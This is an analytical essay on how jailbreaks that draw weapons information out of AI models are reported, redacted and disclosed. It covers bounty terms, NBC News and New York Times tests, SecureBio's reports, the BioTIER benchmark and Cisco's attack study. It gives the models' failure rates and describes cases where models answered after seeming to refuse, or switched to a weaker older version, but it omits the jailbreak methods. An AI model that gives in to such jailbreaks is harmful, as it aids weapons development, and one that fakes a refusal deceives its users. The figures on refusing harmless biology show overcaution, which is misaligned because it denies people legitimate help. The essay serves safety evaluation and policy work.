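| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid programme, open to anyone | No non-disclosure agreement; publication once the timing is agreed; freedom to tell other affected developers |
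| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | Security programme excludes jailbreaks; no promise of action |
| xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI | An email address | Bug bounty excludes problems with the model itself |
| Meta | No route for jailbreaks | Security programme excludes them |

A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak but isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't sign its agreement, has no safe, formal way to report it. Those who do sign submit their work to a developer that grades it by criteria they can't see. Many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the terms of OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5. Their complaints included the lack of any recourse for participants whose submissions OpenAI rejected. Forum commenters aren't a sample of skilled testers, but at least one wrote that the work matched their interests and that signing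 was "a lot to ask".

Developers have a serious reason to ask outsiders to keep quiet, because someone could use a biological jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to how much further the bounty agreements go. A traditional embargo still lets the finder tell other affected parties. The bounty agreements have no end date, and the two researchers believe they also stop participants from warning governments. It is unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

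Anthropic's two programmes offer very different terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The American government had reportedly forced the suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch, so Anthropic needed to show that it handled cyber reports credibly. Biology also justifies some extra caution, because harmful answers remain dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them is fixed. That is a good reason to keep the answers secret for ever, but it does little to justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

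Google excludes jailbreaks deliberately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", for which a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. They disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Google's claim has some merit, since reducing a model's tendency to give harmful answers may take longer than changing a line of code. But the developer can't start that work on a weakness it hasn't heard about, and Google's feedback buttons accept complaints about individual answers, with no place to explain a method.

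In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silences, because a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. They have no direct evidence of xAI's reasons, and an understaffed inbox could also explain the lack of a response.

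CERT/CC lists a vendor's failure to respond among the reasons to publish early. Applied strictly, that rule would have made a jailbreak for chemical weapons public because xAI didn't reply. Barton-Cooper instead disclosed, ten months later, that he had reported a jailbreak and heard nothing back, but he didn't give the method.

### The terms Anthropic sets for other companies

Anthropic also reports flaws to others, since its models now find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets a 90-day limit for reports made before 1 January 2027. For reports made from that date, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. The software's maintainer, the person or group responsible for it, can ask for another 14 days if a fix is under way.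 If attackers are using the flaw, the target is seven days. If the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and publishes when the time runs out.

According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the old 90-day norm assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic believes AI has undermined both assumptions, and it reports that separate finders are discovering the same flaws more often. It also acknowledges that it left some serious flaws unpublished after its own 90-day limit passed, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days.

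A volunteer who maintains a piece of free software can expect Anthropic to publish a serious flaw in it about a month after reporting it. A researcher who reports a biological jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty can never publish anything about it without Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic isn't breaking its own rules, because the software policy generally doesn't apply to reports that outsiders send to the company. But its argument about separate finders applies to jailbreaks as well. One of the two people who wrote the August comparison took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, which other testers can do too.

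Anthropic is more consistent about severity. When it disagrees with a maintainer about how serious a flaw is, it generally accepts the maintainer's view, and it keeps the same right to judge severity itself when it receives jailbreaks. But under the software policy, a maintainer who plays down a serious flaw gains at most 15 days before the deadline, while a bounty participant whose finding Anthropic plays down has no deadline to rely on.

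HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, also asks for more time than it gives others. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* gives vendors 60 days before it publishes a flaw, with a possible 30 more, but only 45 if they don't respond. It asks people who find flaws in its own systems for at least 90 days' notice. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI finds in other people's software lets the maintainers decide who learns of them first. OpenAI's biological bounty also leaves that decision to the recipient of the report, which is OpenAI itself.

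### NBC News and OpenAI in 2025

Journalists at NBC News told the developer first, then published without waiting for a complete fix. They had found a jailbreak that worked on several OpenAI models and produced hundreds of answers about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NBC News sent OpenAI the findings after the company invited people to submit vulnerabilities in August 2025. NBC News published *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) in October, so OpenAI had at most three months' notice.

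| Model | Result with the jailbreak | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, an older model still available in ChatGPT | Gave way in 93% of tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-5-mini, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-5 | Gave way in 49% of tests | OpenAI |
| oss-20b and oss-120b, both open-weight | Gave way in 243 of 250 tests, or 97.2% | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| GPT-5, then the main ChatGPT model | Refused in all 20 tests | No failure found |

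The GPT-5 result doesn't rule out the weakness, because a model that gave way one time in ten would still refuse 20 times in a row in about 12% of such trials. ChatGPT also moved free users who sent more than ten messages in five hours to GPT-5-mini, which gave way about half the time, so fixing only GPT-5 would have left much of ChatGPT exposed.

NBC News published the models' names and the rates, and outlined its method. It withheld the specifics of the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that such requests break the company's rules and that it constantly improves its models against these risks. The article mentions no repair date promised by OpenAI and no deadline set by NBC News.

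The journalists also checked whether other companies' models had the same weakness and whether the harmful answers would work, both of which an evaluator should settle before publishing. They tried the same prompt on the leading models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI then offered, and all of them refused to help with weapons. That suggested OpenAI was the main company to warn, so disclosure could proceed without a coordinator. They also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons from oss-120b. Batalis found that individual steps often appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources, and that together they were unlikely to work. Readers could therefore see that a 97.2% failure rate didn't mean the model had supplied 97 working plans for every 100 requests.

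Under the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, a participant in OpenAI's biological bounty would have needed the company's permission to publish any of this. NBC News was free to publish and decided for itself what to withhold. Its reason for withholding the prompt would no longer apply to o4-mini and GPT-5-mini once OpenAI fixed them, but it would always apply to the two open-weight models, because anyone who had kept a copy of those models could still use the prompt on them.

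## The case for publishing with details removed

The argument for redaction is that the public needs to know the conclusion, but only a few people need the means of reproducing it. Hardly any of NBC News's readers, for example, needed its prompt. The prompt was useful mainly to the engineers who had to repair the models, to anyone checking the claim, and to people who wanted the answers it produced.

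A published article reaches far more people than private review does. If one person in a million would use a working biological jailbreak to do serious harm, an article that disclosed it to five million readers would reach about five such people. An evaluator who sent it to 20 people picked at random would reach one about once in 50,000 tries. Real reviewers are mostly biologists, who could do more with the material than an ordinary reader, so these figures understate the risk of private review. But each reviewer would have to be 250,000 times as likely as an ordinary reader to cause harm for the risks to be equal.

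An evaluator can also publish model M's failure rate, with or without an embargo first, and permanently withhold its 40 answers, which stay dangerous even after a fix. Removing these details protects most when the evaluator needed a jailbreak that took skill to find, and least when M answers plainly worded requests.

### Three published rules

AI developers, evaluators and a government have each published rules on what to remove. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out the developers' version. The Forum is an industry body, and its brief, dated 18 March 2025, reflects preliminary thinking among its member firms. It divides the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers:

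- **Public:** the research question, the general field, an outline of the method, the main results and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** detailed methods, full descriptions of the feared attack and close interpretation of the results. These networks can include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, which go to the developer and, where appropriate, to government agencies. The evaluator may share them more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a preset time, for which the Forum suggests 12 months as an example.

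An evaluation's results can change which tier information belongs in. Main results are normally public, but the Forum advises against publishing one that points to an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. Even a statement that an unnamed model can be exploited belongs in the trusted networks. As a result, the public learns the most about evaluations that find nothing alarming.

Twelve months is a long time by the standards of software security, about eight times CERT/CC's 45 days and four times the 90 days that Project Zero currently allows. It is also a long time in the life of an AI model. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and OpenAI gave the first outside customers access to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that June. A customer who learned of a weakness in GPT-5.5 a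 year after the test would be hearing about a model that OpenAI had already superseded.

Such a finding would embarrass the Forum's members, and their rule lets them avoid most of this. Their worry about misuse may still be sincere, and the Forum consulted outside experts. The Forum also accepts that secrecy about a weakness should end at some point, whereas the terms of Anthropic's biological bounty don't provide for an end. But a developer's view of how long the public should wait to learn of a weakness deserves less weight than its view of which details are dangerous.

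Evaluators have written rules that limit what a developer can remove. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the member that founded and chairs the network. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own principles for applying it. Under these principles, developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes.

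SecureBio also removes hazardous biological information, but it decides for itself what to remove. It bases that decision on its own collection of requests that a model should refuse, consultation with people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. It tells readers whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report alongside the company's so that the company can't quote a favourable line out of context.

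The network extended these ideas in September 2026 to evaluators who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts redaction only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A developer could most easily stretch the exception for intellectual property, for example by claiming that a filter's design is a trade secret. An evaluator can usually answer that claim by reporting the failure without describing how the filter works.

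The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published by ISED, makes openness the default, and the UK AI Security Institute described it as "a case for maximum transparency". But the guidance advises evaluators to prepare different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the finding, but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including the vulnerabilities, to fix the problems.

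ISED asks evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the information they publish, as well as whether each sentence is harmless on its own. It tells them to replace a dangerous set of questions with an account of how they wrote and checked the questions, a general description of the contents, and perhaps invented examples. Some of its reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with misuse. One reason to withhold even harmless test questions is that developers may end up training later models on published ones, and those models will then do better on the test than they would on similar questions they hadn't seen.

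### One finding under the three rules

Suppose an evaluator needed a jailbreak to get M's 40 answers, M is already on the market, and the developer hasn't fixed it. None of the three documents discusses exactly this case, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Part of the finding | Frontier Model Forum | SecureBio | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some unnamed model has weak biological safeguards | Trusted networks | Public | Public |
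| The model is M | Developer, and government agencies where appropriate | Public | Public |
| M answered 40 of 100 requests | Developer, and government agencies where appropriate | Public | Public, with a margin of error |
| The test concerned biology | Public | Public | Public |
| The jailbreak | Developer, and government agencies where appropriate | Not the public | Developer and trusted government institutes |
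| The 100 requests | Developer, other evaluators and security agencies | Not the public; the developer gets no scoring guide | Checked recipients with a legitimate need |
| M's 40 answers | Trusted networks at most | Not the public | Checked recipients with a legitimate need |

SecureBio, ISED and the Forum would all keep the jailbreak, the requests and the answers from the public. They disagree about whether to publish M's name and the failure rate, although the Forum's advice on naming a model that is already on sale is less clear than the table suggests. Customers and legislators would learn of M's weakness if the evaluator followed SecureBio or ISED, but might wait a year if the evaluator followed the Forum.

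The rules also differ in how much they give the developer. SecureBio reports overall scores and doesn't share its answer keys with companies, because a developer that knew exactly which tasks M had failed could train M to pass those tasks and little else. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that no outsider sees. This protects the next test but makes M harder to fix, since an engineer who knows only that M failed 40 times has to work out which tasks it failed. ISED, which expects developers to need detailed findings, gives more weight to fixing the model. An evaluator could serve both aims by giving the developer some of the failed requests and retesting with others.

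The Forum's time limit is a problem for open-weight models. Without a repair, evaluators could release the jailbreak only when the 12 months end, and it would still work as well as it did on the first day. The Forum says only that evaluators "may" share more at that point, and they would have good reason not to. SecureBio and ISED set no date for releasing hazardous details.

### What SecureBio published about GPT-5.6 Sol

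SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much evaluators can publish about a named model while leaving out the hazardous details. Before release, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model with its biological content filters switched off, and to a version without trained refusals. The evaluation included four knowledge tests, three tests of longer tasks, and open-ended conversations between the model and SecureBio's scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge tests, and higher than every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them.

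One of the longer tasks produced a finding that needed careful editing. DNA suppliers use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the task was to design sequences that the software would miss. The version without refusals evaded one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. SecureBio reports this result in its summary and adds that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious actor, but it doesn't identify the method or the program. The version intended for launch refused the task outright.

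A reader can reasonably conclude from the summary that the model has a dangerous ability, that the safeguards blocked it in this test, and that the ability would matter more if somebody removed the safeguards. A DNA supplier would also want to know whether its own software had failed, which the summary doesn't show. SecureBio would have to inform the affected company privately for that part of the finding to do any good.

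SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of safe ones. SecureBio's summary names the model and gives these rates but doesn't include any of the requests.

The summary doesn't state how many high-risk requests there were, but the comparison would hold even if there were only 100, because the 95% confidence interval would then run from about 56% to 75%, well below 90%. The launch documents alone would have given readers a different impression, because OpenAI described the safeguards for GPT-5.6 as its "most robust yet". That description and the comparison can both be true, since a company's best safeguards so far may still be weaker than a rival's.

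The 66% is harder to reconcile with FAR.AI's leaderboard, which placed GPT-5.6 Sol among the two most expensive models to jailbreak of the four it tested. OpenAI may firmly block the requests it considers most dangerous but allow others that SecureBio would refuse, or the two teams may have tested different settings. Withholding the requests that the model answered has a real drawback, because readers who could see them might be able to tell which explanation is right.

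The summary also doesn't state whether OpenAI's filters were on during testing, which readers need to know. Its wording suggests that SecureBio tested the released model with the filters on, but doesn't make this clear. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio warned that it couldn't draw a clear conclusion about how often that model would refuse dangerous requests in public use, because the filters had been off. Repeating that warning, or stating that it no longer applied, wouldn't have revealed anything dangerous.

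The GPT-5.5 report has a good example of redaction within a quotation. The model sometimes said it couldn't help with a task and then gave much of the answer anyway. SecureBio quoted one such reply but replaced the dangerous purpose and the correct answers with bracketed descriptions. Readers can see that the model didn't really refuse, which a refusal rate alone would have hidden, and they learn nothing they could use.

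SecureBio also disclosed the limits of its testing. It had access to GPT-5.5 for a week, and three scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the model. They found that an innocent-sounding reason could sometimes weaken a refusal, but they didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model and said they were uncertain whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

### What The New York Times left out

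Journalists face the same choices with a much larger audience. A New York Times investigation in April 2026, which also ran in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, drew on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. The Times described the conversations in general terms and left out details at the scientists' request.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for its maker before release. The chatbot described how to alter a pathogen to resist treatment and how to spread it in public. Relman asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name or some other details, for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

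Leaving out the chatbot's name does more harm than leaving out the pathogen's. Readers can still learn what kind of help the chatbot gave and why it alarmed an expert without knowing the pathogen. But if they don't know which chatbot it was, they can't avoid it, other evaluators can't test it, and the company has no public criticism to answer. Nobody outside can judge whether Relman was right about the new safeguards. A desire to prevent misuse explains why the pathogen is unnamed, but keeping the chatbot unnamed protects the company. Limits on non-disclosure agreements, which the AI Evaluator Forum has called for, might have allowed Relman to name the chatbot.

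The newspaper did name the models in other conversations. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied transcripts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others he considered too dangerous to share. Esvelt and other scientists worried that such articles could guide attackers, but hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

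Esvelt had already tried showing the problem to a smaller audience. In 2023 he helped prepare a demonstration in which ChatGPT gave accurate instructions for assembling a lethal pathogen. He packed the unassembled biological materials in a box, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting. The officials there saw far more convincing evidence than any newspaper could responsibly print. Nearly three years later, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus when the Times tried a standard jailbreak.

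Redaction took almost nothing away from some of the article's most useful findings. Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about the microbe, Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an earlier version, which then went into detail. Anthropic replied that the switch was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Readers don't need to know which microbe it was to follow that dispute or to see that the change hadn't reached every available version.

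Redaction was less complete for the ideas behind an attack. The newspaper outlined some of the chatbots' suggestions without giving instructions. In Bostrom's terms, these outlines are idea hazards. An editor can cleanly remove a name or a quantity, but an article about a model suggesting new forms of attack has to give the reader some idea of what the model suggested.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disputed the danger, saying the conversations lacked enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that the Gemini transcripts contained public, harmless information, and the company said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

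The Times had shown the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The article also quoted Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, who doubted that an amateur could build a virus but was concerned about experienced people using AI.

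These experts and the companies may disagree less than it appears. A transcript can be useless to a novice and contain mostly public information, yet still save a trained biologist some work. Readers can't judge how much without seeing what the Times removed. The newspaper also had its own interest in the story because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, and it disclosed the lawsuit to readers.

### Whether readers can trust a redacted finding

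The main objection to redaction is that readers can't check evidence the evaluator has removed. This matters more for the severity of M's answers than for its failure rate, which others can test with new requests. A company can call the withheld answers harmless with little risk of being contradicted, much as Intel dismissed Niels Ferguson's unpublished finding.

The evaluator may also be wrong, or may have removed more detail than safety required. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses several pressures on evaluators. The question on its checklist is whether staff work for the developer "simultaneously" with the evaluation, which leaves out a recent job or a pending offer. Bak-Coleman reports that in a METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Many journals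 ask authors about ties from the preceding few years.

Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope that the developer will invite it back. SecureBio refuses payment that depends on its results, but like any outside group it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Such an evaluator could remove an awkward detail by calling it hazardous, and readers would be unable to tell. There is no evidence that SecureBio has done this, and its publication of the 66% figure counts against it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the network's twelve member organisations, which it describes as closely tied to the AI industry and to a small group of charitable funders.

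SecureBio's promise to state whether redactions affect its conclusions is a partial answer. For M, a usefully specific statement would be: "We removed the jailbreak and all 40 answers. The failure rate doesn't depend on them, but our view that the answers would help a trained person does." Readers would then know which claim to treat with caution. The evaluator that made the cuts also writes the statement, so the statement does more to prevent misunderstanding than dishonesty.

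Private review by other experts goes further, because someone else sees the missing material. The Times's seven readers could confirm that the transcripts existed and judge the biology. But review works better if the experts aren't all chosen by one side. An evaluator could give the same 40 answers to reviewers it picks and to others the developer nominates, then publish how much the reviewers disagreed. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let embedded evaluators report such disagreements, among themselves and with the company's staff.

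In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) made private review part of a reporting standard. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology, and the team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers dangerous capabilities rather than safeguards and is meant mainly for the reports that developers issue with new models, but its treatment of sensitive details would suit a finding like M's equally well.

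A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were running, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer loses no points for leaving out sensitive information as long as it gives that information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in a statement.

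STREAM also asks for a sample question and answer from each test, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model example that leaves out the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see what kind of task it was, roughly how many words were removed from each passage, and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. This is far more informative than a statement that sensitive details were omitted.

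The independent statement has limits. Readers have to trust the body that makes it, and STREAM assesses how fully a developer reports a test, not how good the test was, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts argue for more openness from a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Their argument is sound, because a model that couldn't do the dangerous tasks in a test has produced little that anyone needs to hide.

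No developer fully met the standard when its creators first applied it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing them because they were among the most detailed then available. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none.

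That count combines the best parts of three documents, so it overstates how well each one did. On their best-reported tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report five of 19. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

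Safety concerns could explain some of the omissions. None of the reports included a sample question or a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and either could help someone misuse the model if published carelessly. But a question with details blacked out or an independent statement would have met the criterion. Other omissions had no obvious connection with misuse. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest.

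OpenAI's report shows how a seemingly harmless choice of test format can change a conclusion. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on practical virology, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. But OpenAI could have warned readers, without revealing any virology, that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

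## Whether the weak model should be named

Evaluators who agree to withhold a jailbreak may still disagree about whether to name the model it works on. SecureBio and ISED would name the model while its safeguards were still weak. The Frontier Model Forum addresses the question twice in its brief and gives different answers.

In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns evaluators who report which models they tested against drawing "undue attention to especially vulnerable models", such as those that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. It tells evaluators to name the model if the results wouldn't significantly increase biological risk, "or if the model is already publicly available". The Forum accepts that naming a public model may add to the hazard, but wants outside security experts to have a chance to reduce it. Later, it tells evaluators not to publish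 that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if this could significantly increase biological risk, and there it makes no exception for public models.

M is already on sale, so an evaluator could cite one passage to support naming it and the other to oppose it. The advice is consistent if it means an evaluator may list M among the models tested but not single it out as the weak one. That works only in a study that covers several models and doesn't report each one's failures separately. MLCommons came close to this when it gave eight named models an overall grade and pooled the results for each kind of harm.

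### How BioTIER works

SecureBio went much further in July 2026, when *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gave a refusal rate for each of 52 named models from 10 developers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* announced a public tracker that the organisation plans to update as new models appear.

BioTIER consists of 542 prompts in three sets. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval.

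| Set | Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics that carry the highest risk | No general user |
| Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern | 149 | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions that border on risky topics | Everyone |

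A model offered to the public should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt to each model ten times, without a jailbreak or any follow-up messages. They counted a refusal if the developer's filter blocked the exchange or the reply left out the specific substance the prompt asked for. Three smaller models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judged the replies by majority vote and agreed about 96% of the time. Partial answers, wrong answers and answers with warnings all counted as answers.

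Of the 52 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest dangerous prompts, 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, 96.4%. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

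Naming only the developer or the model family would have been too vague, because eight versions of Claude refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Similar model names are also easy to confuse. SecureBio's announcement lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the models whose score fell, but the model in the paper is GPT-5.5, which the team tested as a separate product.

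Apart from a few published examples, SecureBio gives the prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who ask for them. It also withholds the topic of one theme, which the paper refers to only by a code. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Publishing the topic would probably have done more harm than naming any model, because someone intending harm could have asked almost any model about it.

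Marshall and colleagues don't mention giving the developers any notice. They disclose that several AI firms and two charitable funders helped pay for BioTIER's development, and that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing. But they don't name the firms, so readers who look up how each of the 52 models scored can't tell whether any of the developers near the top contributed money.

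### How the scores changed between May and July

Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July, using the same prompts and the same grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

SecureBio's announcement describes these as changes over the three months when the team was finishing the work, though the two tests of each model were only weeks apart. In that time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 changed places, so a buyer who relied on the May figures in August would have picked the wrong one as the stricter model. Old data alone can therefore make criticism of a named developer unfair, and the remedy is to print the date beside the score and test again.

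Gemini's improvement followed public criticism and might be a result of it. In April, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) compared four chatbots and singled out Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier version, because its abilities seemed to be outpacing its moderation. On 29 April, Dance's New York Times investigation, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, named Gemini alongside ChatGPT and Claude. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, but by July it refused nearly three-quarters. The BioTIER paper can't have prompted the improvement, because SecureBio published it after the score had risen.

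The order of events doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change. The Times also named ChatGPT, and GPT-5.5 then became 15 percentage points more permissive. It named Claude too, but Claude Opus 4.8 already had a refusal rate of about 95%, which left little room to improve. So of the two developers the Times named that had an obvious weakness to repair, one improved and the other got worse.

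Google may also have been planning the change anyway. In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a filter outside the model, and in July almost all of them did, which suggests that Google switched on a new filter. Such filters can take months to build and test. On 16 July, Google DeepMind (2026) described a standing process in which its biologists and outside partners identify threats, test the models and add safeguards. SecureBio noted that Google had also recently changed its mental health safeguards, so the biology filter may have been part of a wider revision. Only Google's internal records could show when it decided on the filter and why.

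Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse far more dangerous requests, while the model's score on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points. This answers the objection that stricter safeguards must also hinder ordinary biology.

### Cisco's tests

In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* repeated the story and gave an attack success rate of 88% in its headline.

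That figure almost certainly comes from a different study. In *Proprietary Problems*, published by Cisco on 27 May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies on harmful requests of every kind. In single-message tests, hate speech and profanity got through most often. The 88% is the failure rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. It isn't specific to biology, and it doesn't describe ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Readers couldn't have known this from the headline, and the three developers whose products the article named had reason to complain.

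The May study also shows that the choice of test can affect which model appears weak. Conley and Chang measured how often an attack succeeded with one message and, separately, over a conversation in which the attacker could adapt.

| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

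Nova 2 Lite was the weakest of these four models when judged on single messages, but the strongest of all 15 when judged on conversations. Results also depended on settings. When the team switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the success rate over conversations fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. In BioTIER, which tested the reasoning version with single messages, the model refused 77.3% of the dangerous prompts, more than any OpenAI model. Both teams could defend their results, but "Grok 4.1 Fast is unsafe" would be a poor summary of either.

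In its own account of the study, Cisco named all 15 models but described the attacks only by broad family and quoted none of them. It doesn't mention telling the developers first. Cisco concludes that no base model is safe against a patient attacker and that protection therefore has to sit outside the model, which is where the product it sells, AI Defense, operates. As Conley and Chang acknowledge, the study tested base models without the filters that a finished product may include, so the results can make the products people use look weaker than they are. This doesn't make the rates false, but a buyer should know it before replacing one chatbot with another.

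Conley and Chang were more careful about narrow results, warning that most of their figures for one model on one category of harm rest on only five attacks. If 45% of such attacks succeeded against a model, it would still resist five in a row about 5% of the time. A sample that small is too weak a basis for naming a model as safe or unsafe on biology.

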